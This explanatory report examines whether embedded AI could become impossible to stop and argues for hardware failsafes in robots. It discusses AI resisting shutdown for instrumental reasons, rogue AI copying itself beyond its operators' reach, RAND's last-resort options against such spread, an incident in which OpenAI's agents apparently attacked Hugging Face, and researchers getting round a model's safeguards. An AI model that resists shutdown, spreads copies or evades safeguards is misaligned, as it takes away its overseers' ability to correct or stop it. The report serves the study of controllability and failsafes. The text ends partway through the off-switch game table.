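# Whether embedded AI could become impossible to stop, and the case for hardware failsafes in robots

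## What would it mean for an AI to be impossible to stop?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human judgement, from answering letters to steering a car. Some of it runs in data centres and reaches users over the internet, and some of it controls robots. Since at least 1960, scientists and engineers have worried that people might one day be unable to switch such systems off. This worry has led to an argument in two parts. The first is that AI may become impossible to stop because people depend on it too much, because it has been copied too widely, or because it resists being shut down. The second is that robots that are faster and stronger than people therefore need a way to be stopped that works independently of the AI and its software.

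People often call the remedy a kill switch, meaning any way of halting a system at once. In September 2026 the governor of California told a panel of experts to consider one for advanced AI, The Indian Express (2026) reported. The British government rejected calls for one, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The phrase suggests a factory, where one big switch shuts off all the machines, as Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Nitzberg thinks a kill switch for AI is still more of an aspiration.

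Nobody could build a single button to shut down all of AI, if only because nobody controls all of it, as Thierry Poibeau of the French National Centre for Scientific Research points out in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* The same article adds that an operator who controls the machines and services a specific system runs on can shut that system down. So the useful question is what would prevent someone from stopping a particular system.

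### Four meanings of "impossible to stop"

Sometimes a machine can't be stopped because it has no mechanism for doing so. Once a firework rocket's fuse has burned into the casing, for example, nobody can call the rocket back, because its maker built in no way to do it. AI in a data centre seldom has this problem. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. A robot comes closer to the rocket if it carries its own battery, its only stop command is in its own program, and that program hangs.

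In other cases, there is a way to stop each copy of an AI, but nobody can reach all the copies. AI is software, so anyone with the files and enough computing power can run another copy, and stopping one leaves the others running. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, describes in the NDTV article a case in which AI spreads a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Defenders would then have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device.

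People may also be able to stop an AI but choose not to because they would lose too much. Suppose engineers find cracks in a town's only bridge. The council could close it in ten minutes with two barriers, but leaves it open for another winter because the hospital is on the far bank. Papernot expects something similar with AI: the more of daily life runs on it, the more legitimate work stops when somebody cuts off its computing power. A system is entrenched when removing it would cause so much loss that those able to remove it do not. That loss can also fall on a single company rather than the whole public. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, places the difficulty with the company, which would have to turn off its own revenue.

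Last, the system may resist being stopped. The usual argument is that an AI system with a task to finish will often do better at it if it keeps running, which gives it an incentive to prevent shutdown whatever the task is. This incentive doesn't require ill will. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by NDTV, that talk of kill switches can feed the misleading idea that AI's greatest risk is a will of its own. He sees growing dependence on AI as the more concrete danger.

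*Can't we just unplug it?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay prompted by a question from British foreign ministry officials, gives a longer list. It names six properties that make a system hard to unplug: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Four of them fit the meanings above fairly well. Robustness (having no single point of failure) and expansionism (replication and growth) put copies out of reach, dependence makes shutdown more harmful, and defence is resistance. The other two, rapidity and imperceptibility, can make a switch useless even if it works, does no harm and meets no resistance, because people may press it too late or see no reason to press it.

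According to the essay, these properties also come in degrees, and enough of any one of them will do. That seems right, and it means that "impossible" is nearly always too strong. People usually mean that stopping the system would be very hard or very expensive. The kind of obstacle still matters, because fitting a switch would completely solve the problem with the rocket but wouldn't help with the bridge.

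### Wiener on speed, Joy on dependence

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, worried that people might intervene too late to stop a machine. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it.

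Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. It adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position according to its record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he argued that a machine that works much faster than its operators can finish its task before they understand what it was doing, and by then their criticism is useless.

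Wiener argued that people act by feedback, correcting what they do by watching its results. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about the position of his limbs. The ability to act is of little use without the information about when to act. If a machine processes data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner can switch it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

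Wiener's evidence is thin. The programmer who lost at checkers could still have cut the power, and Wiener argues from board games to disaster mostly by analogy and through the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. But his logical point still holds, and it explains why he didn't propose a better switch as the remedy. He wrote that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

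Forty years later the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and at the time its chief scientist, brought the worry about dependence to a wide audience. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes at length a passage he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Readers of that book learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage", which has to be judged separately from its author.

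One scenario supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. People let the machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, and each handover is sensible by itself. Power shifts to the machines without anyone intending to give it up or any machine seizing it. In time, the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make. By then, people cannot just turn the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide."

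The passage starts from the enormous assumption that machines will be better than people at everything, and gives no evidence for it. It also assumes that nobody maintains the old ways of doing things as a backup, as a hospital maintains a generator. But the mechanism may not require machines that are better at everything. Being better at a few things that everybody needs might be enough, and whether that is happening is a factual question. Kaczynski also considered a second possibility, which quotations of the passage tend to leave out, in which people keep control of the large systems but those in control are a tiny elite. "We could turn it off" can therefore mean that a few other people could.

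Joy also worried that robots could copy themselves. A bomb blows up only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many." He had spent much of 25 years working on computer networks, where self-copying programs were already a familiar nuisance. He thought those programs could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network, while self-copying robots could do substantial damage in the physical world.

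### Embedded in society and embedded in a machine

With that remark, Joy moved from one kind of embedding to another, as the two-part argument does. When Papernot speaks of AI "embedded in all of our institutions and businesses", he means that organisations have built their work around it. AI can also be embedded in a machine, where it controls a body. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) calls this embodied AI and contrasts it with virtual AI, because an embodied system can exist in, learn from and act in the physical world. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical entity that can sense itself or the world around it.

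In this report, "embedded AI" means AI built into the services, institutions and machines that people rely on. (Engineers use "embedded system" more narrowly, for the small computer inside a washing machine or a car's brakes.) The term covers both AI that people depend on and AI that controls a physical machine, and a system can be one without being the other. Software that plans a hospital's operations may be deeply entrenched and have no moving parts, while a robot lawnmower can cut off a toe although nobody's livelihood depends on it. Anyone who applies a conclusion about one kind to the other should therefore explain why it holds for both.

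*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for RAND, describes robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be the AI tools that hundreds of millions of people already use. If people lost control of an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself), a robot body would amplify the consequences. The paper argues for settling designs early because, as robots multiply, the machines and their users' habits "may become more embedded and harder to change". Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and they think that existing good practice, properly applied, could deal with those risks. The catastrophes they describe involve large numbers of agile robots controlled by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can.

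A third reason, seldom stated but probably the most persuasive, is that a robot looks like something people could actually switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* observes that for powerful AI systems running across many computers, "there's no single plug to pull." A robot, by contrast, is a single object in one place. When President Trump said that people would always have something to stop AI, he used a robot as his example: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." So even if nobody can stop the AI, perhaps somebody can stop the body. However, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing about AI in physical machines, call the safety implications of a body largely unknown and think it may make shut-off much harder.

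### Two ways to keep a lift from falling

The second part of the argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of safeguard, and an ordinary lift can have both. A program reads the car's speed from a sensor and signals the motor to slow down when the speed is too high. Separately, a rope that travels with the car turns a wheel fitted with weights. As the wheel spins faster, the weights swing outward, and above a set speed they trip a catch that grips the rope. The rope then pulls wedges on the car against the steel guide rails until the car stops.

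The speed limit in the program is a **software-based control**, a limit or stop command that works only if a program runs correctly. The term also covers rules that developers train into an AI model, such as a rule against striking people. The wedges are a **hardware failsafe**, a physical mechanism that brings a machine to a safer state without depending on the software that controls it. The weights still swing outward if the program crashes or the sensor reads a falling car as stationary.

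The wedges are valuable because of their **independence**, which means that whatever makes the main controller fail does not also disable the safeguard. Being made of metal does not guarantee this. A brake that closes only when the program sends a signal still depends on software, and so does a red button wired to a computer whose program has to detect the press. Removing the software does not help much if the controller and the safeguard still share some other weakness. If a brake needs mains power to close, one power cut can disable both the controller and the brake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables a system and its backup together.

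The wedges also work without anyone having to make a decision. They close when the car reaches a set speed, whether or not a person has noticed the danger. But they respond only to speed, whereas a program could slow the car gently and bring it level with the next floor. After the wedges close, the passengers are stuck between floors until somebody lets them out. This still meets the definition, which requires only a safer state than falling.

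### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms, the argument can be stated as six premises and a conclusion. This is a reconstruction, and not everyone who wants failsafes in robots would accept all of it.

1. People are building AI into services, institutions and machines on which they rely.
2. Some of that AI will become impossible to stop in at least one of the four meanings: no mechanism exists, nobody can reach all the copies, stopping costs too much, or the system works against being stopped.
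3. Robots give AI a body, and a person cannot count on outrunning or overpowering a robot that is faster and stronger than people are.
4. Software-based controls are not enough for such a robot, because a fault, an attacker or the AI itself may defeat them.
5. Engineers can build a hardware failsafe that is independent of the robot's software.
6. Setting off that failsafe leaves the people nearby safer than letting the robot carry on.
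7. Therefore robots that are faster and stronger than people should have a hardware failsafe.

Premises 1 and 2 are about AI in general, and the rest of the argument is about robots. The conclusion depends on the first two premises much less than the "therefore" in the popular version implies. Factories fitted kill switches to machines that contained no AI, because a machine with a simple fault can crush a hand. Someone who thinks premise 2 is science fiction could accept premises 3 to 6 and still want the failsafe.

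Suppose premise 2 is true in the sense of the cracked bridge, and a city cannot do without its robots. Even if every robot had a flawless mechanical stop, the city would still have to decide to use it.

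## How could society come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off?

A system can gradually become impossible to remove through ordinary decisions. Each one saves somebody time or money, and the people making them may never think about shutdown. Ordering stock for a supermarket chain is a good example, because it is dull work that somebody has to do every day.

### How a system becomes entrenched

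Suppose a grocery chain buys an AI system that predicts what each shop will sell and orders stock from suppliers. Managers try it in a few shops, find that it wastes less food than the human planners did, and extend it to the rest. At this point they could go back to human planning within a week, because the planners still work there and remember how to do the job.

Competition may push the chain to go further. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that hand more decisions to AI, and may eventually be unable to compete. AI is also easier to expand than a workforce, because a good planner takes years to train and another copy of a program needs only computing power.

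Then the skill disappears as planners retire and the chain doesn't replace them. This can start before the AI can do the whole job, because firms and workers stop investing in a skill when they expect a machine to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects computers to do the ordering trains for something else, and the resulting shortage of planners gives the chain another reason to automate.

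Spare capacity tends to disappear as well. With better forecasts the chain can hold less stock, so it sells a warehouse that used to hold two weeks of tinned food. The sale looks like a pure saving in the accounts, but those tins would have kept the shelves full while people dealt with a failure.

Meanwhile, other businesses start to rely on the system. A bakery uses the chain's forecasts to plan its night shifts, and a haulage firm uses them to schedule its lorries. Neither has a contract with the company that made the AI, so the chain may not know how many people a shutdown would affect. Governments have rescued banks for a similar reason, judging them "too big to fail" because their collapse would take down many other things that people value.

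By then many people have a reason to defend the system. The AI company wants its fees, the baker wants her forecasts, and the chain's managers don't want to explain empty shelves. They may all be acting in good faith. The baker may be right if she says a shutdown would ruin her, and anyone who wants to stop the system has to address her objection.

### Why people don't act earlier

It is hard to stop a harmful technology before people depend on it. David Collingridge explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and the problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do or what they should change. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is built into so many other things that changing it is slow and expensive.

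Dependence on AI makes the problem of Wiener's bottle factory worse, because switching the system off becomes more disruptive while the owner is still learning that he should.

The dilemma is a tendency that people can weaken in two ways. Testing can reveal some harms before a technology spreads, and keeping alternatives available can make it easier to change course later. Collingridge put more faith in the second. Since people often cannot predict what a technology will do, he thought they should prefer choices that are easy to correct and do limited damage if they turn out to be wrong.

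### What stopping would cost

A simple sum shows how quickly the price can rise. The cost of stopping a system is roughly

**daily loss × days until a substitute works + cost of the replacement**

In an example with invented figures, a chain uses AI to order only snacks in the first year. If the AI were switched off, the chain would lose £20,000 a day, and its planners could take over in five days. By the sixth year the AI orders everything and the planners have gone, so the chain would have to hire and train new ones.

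| | Daily loss | Days until a substitute works | Replacement | Total cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | £20,000 | 5 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Year 6, no manual fallback | £400,000 | 60 | £2 million | £26 million |
| Year 6, with a manual fallback | £400,000 | 10 | £2 million | £6 million |

The daily loss is now 20 times larger and the delay 12 times longer, so the loss during the wait has grown 240-fold, from £100,000 to £24 million. If the chain had given the AI just as much work but kept its planners in practice, so that they could take over in ten days, that loss would have been only £4 million.

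Managers who care only about money will stop an AI system when they expect a fault to cost more than stopping does. Suppose they discover a fault that will cost £10 million. They will stop the system if a manual fallback keeps the cost of stopping below that amount. Without the fallback, stopping would cost more than the fault, so they will leave the system running, even though the fault and the off switch are the same.

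A firm may give up its fallback because keeping it costs more than the firm expects it to save. Suppose a supermarket chain spends £1 million a year on a small team of planners who order by hand for part of each month, and the team would save the chain £20 million if it ever had to stop the AI. The team pays for itself only if the chance of that is above 5% a year. A manager who thinks the chance is 2% will cut the team, and on the chain's own accounts she will be correct. But those accounts leave out the losses to the baker, the haulage firm and the customers who would have nowhere to buy food. This is an argument for requiring fallbacks by law in some industries, as with hospital generators, rather than leaving the decision to each firm.

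The formula simplifies a lot. Losses may be small for two days and then jump when the shelves empty, and a substitute usually takes over gradually. The formula also assumes that no other chain has to stop its AI at the same time. If every supermarket bought the same AI and had to stop it in the same week, they would all be trying to hire the same few planners, and 60 days would be optimistic.

### From one firm to a whole society

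Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. If AI does the work instead, people could lose their influence over all three. They call this gradual disempowerment, to distinguish it from stories in which an AI suddenly seizes control.

On this account, people influence large systems both through explicit acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and by being needed. A strike works because the employer cannot run the factory without the strikers. A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a reason to educate its workers and keep them fairly content, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue as a partial example of how a government that needs its citizens less can also listen to them less. A state funded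 mainly by taxes on AI profits might behave the same way.

In the supermarket example, stopping the AI is expensive but the managers are still in charge. Gradual disempowerment would also weaken the people who might demand a shutdown, since they could no longer threaten to withhold anything that the economy or the state needed.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems will keep each other in check. The state could regulate companies that go too far, but companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing the state. Supporting the replaced workers can also create a new weakness. If a government taxes AI companies and gives them the money, they can pay their rent, but they now depend on the government for their income and contribute little that it needs.

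People might not object much, either. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, they are richer than before but have a smaller share of influence. In the worse one, they struggle to afford land, energy and food in an economy that no longer produces much for them. The paper says that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

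The individual mechanisms are believable, and several have historical precedents, but the full conclusion needs a much stronger premise, that AI will outcompete people in almost everything societies need done. If nurses, electricians and soldiers remain necessary, they keep some bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Nobody has measured the process. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, which would at least give both sides of the debate the same data.

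Ordinary entrenchment needs none of this. One system that does one important job is enough, provided that nobody else can do the job quickly.

### Do people lose the skill?

Whether people could take over the work an AI does depends partly on their skill, which surveys of AI use don't measure. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks firms whether they use AI, and a firm that could stop using it today gives the same answer as one that would have to close without it. A better test is to take the AI away and see how well people do the work.

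Researchers have done something close to this with endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. During a colonoscopy, they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

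Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, explains that four Polish centres had introduced AI into routine practice, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. The same 19 experienced endoscopists did all 1,443, and their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it was still associated with AI exposure after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

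If the AI caused this fall, doctors were missing adenomas they would have found a few months earlier. But the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and the review warns that differences between the patients in the two periods, the season, or a longer trend may explain part of the fall. The review found no other study that measured deskilling directly.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian trial that Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published in June 2026, found no such effect. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and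 was 36.3% after its removal, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. The rate among the six experienced doctors barely changed, going from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

The trial has weaknesses too. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase (one did 14), so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. The averages also combine gains and losses, since six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same.

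The two studies may both be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade some time after doctors stop using AI. In terms of the formula, a shutdown would then lead to a period of worse work, but the old way of working would still be available.

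Neither study tests the more worrying possibility of anticipatory disinvestment, in which people never learn the skill in the first place. All these doctors had done colonoscopies without AI before the research began, so they had a skill to fall back on. Anticipatory disinvestment would take many years to show up in studies like these.

### What happened when someone withdrew an AI

Companies and governments have already withdrawn AI systems that many people used. The most abrupt case involved Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic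 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got around the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts also objected in an open letter headed by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos. According to SC Media, the letter called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting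 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports this with tests in which several weaker models, including competitors' models, found the same flaws.

The critics meant that the suspension achieved little. But if other models could do the same work, the suspension also can't have disrupted those users much, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so nobody had dismissed their planners or sold a warehouse because of it. The episode shows that a government can have a model switched off within hours when one company controls access to it, but it is a poor test of whether that would work once people depended on the model.

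Some of the company's commercial interests also favoured cooperation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the government could interfere with the sale. Anthropic got its model back by promising the government earlier access to future models and by adding a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often.

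GPT-4o is a better example of people defending a system. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they saw GPT-4o as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure was low partly because people with free accounts could no longer choose it. The protests delayed the removal by about six months. They came more from attachment than from practical need, since GPT-5 could do the same work and was available from the first day.

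The third case concerns the government as a customer. Bove recounts that the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but he gave the Department of Defense and some other agencies six months to phase them out. This suggests roughly how long a large organisation may need to replace an AI built into its work, even when its leader is eager to remove it. Competitors' models were the obvious substitute. This wasn't a clean removal, however, because Anthropic fought the measures in court and federal agencies were among the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in late June.

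### The case against worrying

A sceptic can fairly say that in all these cases the people in charge could order a shutdown, and that two of the models were switched off. Competition between companies that sell similar models also shortens the wait for a working substitute, because a customer who loses one model can switch to another.

This is a good reply when the problem is confined to one product, but it is much weaker when the reason for stopping one model also applies to its rivals, such as a flaw they share. Anthropic said the government's standard, applied to the whole industry, would essentially halt all new model releases. A firm whose only backup for its AI is another company's AI is protected against a dispute with its supplier, but it could still lose both systems to a single cause. The manual fallback in the supermarket example doesn't have that weakness.

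Societies have also got rid of technologies that were far more entrenched than any AI is now. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it made engines run better, and eventually most of the world's cars ran on leaded petrol. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

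Even very deep dependence can be undone, given a substitute and enough time. Refineries learned to make good petrol without lead, carmakers built engines for it, and filling stations sold both kinds for years while old cars wore out. People kept breathing lead during those decades, but a government that banned leaded petrol overnight in 1970 would have left most drivers without fuel. A similarly gradual phase-out might work for an AI that does slow, tolerable harm, but it wouldn't help with one that has to stop immediately.

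## Could an AI be too widespread, or too unwilling, to be shut down?

Suppose a company and its government agree to shut down an AI today and accept whatever losses follow. Their dependence on the AI is then no longer the obstacle, but they could still fail if copies of it are running on computers they can't reach, or if the AI works against the shutdown.

### One owner, many buildings

The language model behind a service such as ChatGPT is a huge file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to calculate each answer. The company can load copies onto thousands of machines and send each question to whichever is free. Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out. If a fire closed one centre, the others could take over its work, and customers might notice only a delay.

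Running a model in many places protects it from accidents and from an outsider who attacks a single building, so nobody can stop it by pulling one plug. But its owner can still stop every copy, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

That changes once somebody else has the weights. Some companies publish theirs for anyone to download, and a thief could copy weights that a company keeps secret. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that a clever enough AI might have copies running elsewhere before its operators noticed a problem. In all these cases, the company's stop command reaches only its own machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that this kind of spread "could make control of models impossible."

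How bad the spread is depends on how many copies there are and where they run. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, which few people own. In Barnett and colleagues' optimistic scenario, a rogue AI has therefore reached only a few data centres, which authorities can easily find and shut off. In their pessimistic scenario, many copies run on ordinary people's computers.

The more copies there are, the harder it is to find them all. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. With 20 copies, they have an 82% chance of finding them all. With 1,000 copies, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and they will miss about ten on average. A surviving copy is only a serious problem if it can spread again or do harm by itself, and a copy on a slow home computer may be able to do neither.

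### RAND's three last resorts

Michael Vermeer of RAND, who thinks a local cut-off would be easy, has also studied what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he considers three options that might work globally and that the US could use alone at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, which he thinks would probably be better whenever people know where the targets are.

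The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and can burn out attached electronics. Vermeer estimates that one warhead would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads.

Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people would need in order to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

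Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer considers doing in three ways:

- **Routing.** Network companies constantly tell each other which routes lead where. If the largest of them all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would have to control almost all of these companies at the same moment, and most of them are probably based abroad.
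- **The address directory.** A directory called the domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters on US territory. But many other computers store copies of the directory, so names would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Cables and exchanges.** The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes.

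Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies without using the internet, while banks, emergency services and factories would lose a network they rely on. So the spread of an AI can bring back the problem of dependence even if nobody depends on the AI itself, because people depend on the network it uses.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send out other AI programs. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself as widely as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another kind, hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue copies and delete them. The hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had only stolen computing power. These programs would also do less damage than nuclear warheads or an internet shutdown.

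But they are still only ideas, and Vermeer suspects that a program independent enough to win might be too independent to control. Ideally, he would give the vermin their own kill switch, but he points out that the rogue AI might discover it and use it against them.

Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential. This is weaker than saying that nobody could stop a widespread AI. He excludes any option that needs other countries' help, although most countries would presumably want to help in a catastrophe that threatened them too. He also says that more options would be available if governments had planned together beforehand.

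### Finding the right thing to switch off

Barnett and colleagues have drawn up an initial list of what authorities would need in an emergency. It has four items:

1. They would need to track down a rogue AI, meaning find the physical machines it is running on. Barnett and colleagues say this could be "very difficult or effectively impossible."
2. They would need to slow its spread. Companies that rent out computing power, move money or offer online work could check that their customers are real people. Security teams could also repair weaknesses in advance, and publicity campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with the AI.
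3. They would need a last resort. Shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres is fairly straightforward. For one that has spread to personal computers, the paper suggests research into shutting off parts of the power grid, electromagnetic weapons and cyberweapons, but it is unsure whether any of these could work.
4. They would need circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that one failure does not set off others.

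The circuit breakers would limit the damage while people were still trying to stop the AI, but they wouldn't stop it themselves. They would also be useful if the cause turned out to be an ordinary software fault. The paper recommends preparing long before an emergency, such as by recording where AI chips are and perhaps building in ways to switch them off.

An AI has to be found before it can be shut down, and finding it may take days even when its owner is looking. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, was attacked from July 11 to July 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

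RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise had a similar delay built in. Participants played the president's security advisers during a global cyberattack, and learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Finding out who was responsible emerged as one of their main needs. Even a perfect kill switch is useless during such a delay, because nobody knows which system to use it on.

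### Why almost any goal could be a reason to stay on

Some people argue that an AI would never resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts the usual answer, from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that almost any task gives an AI a reason to stay on until it has finished. As Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

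The argument applies even to a robot that doesn't care about its own survival, but only if its program can model the world well enough to predict that being switched off means failing at its task, and has an easy way to make a shutdown less likely. A kettle has a task but meets neither condition, so it won't resist being switched off.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI may have several goals at once. Staying on may help a robot fetch coffee, but if the robot also gives weight to what people want, resisting them works against that goal. Whether it resists then depends on how much weight each goal has, and the argument doesn't establish those weights. Thorstad adds that people usually use the argument to show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Such a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals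 an AI might have, giving it a reason to accept a shutdown.

Thorstad is right that the argument leaves out the other goals. But he is writing about catastrophe, and a robot could hurt somebody by resisting shutdown for ten seconds. He doesn't expect even sceptics to deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations if developers do little to prevent it.

Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, has formalized this worry as a theorem about an agent that can affect whether somebody presses its shutdown button. As Thorstad explains it, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button being pressed if it expects a better result from staying on, and will try to press the button itself if it expects a better result from being off.

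Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picked up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. People also seldom ask an agent to shut down without a reason, so an agent that takes the request seriously may conclude that continuing would end badly.

### The off-switch game

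Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already worked out a mathematical version of this idea. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. The robot is programmed to pursue only what is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is. In the simplest version of the game, the human knows what is good for her.

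As an invented example, suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot lets her decide, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
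| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

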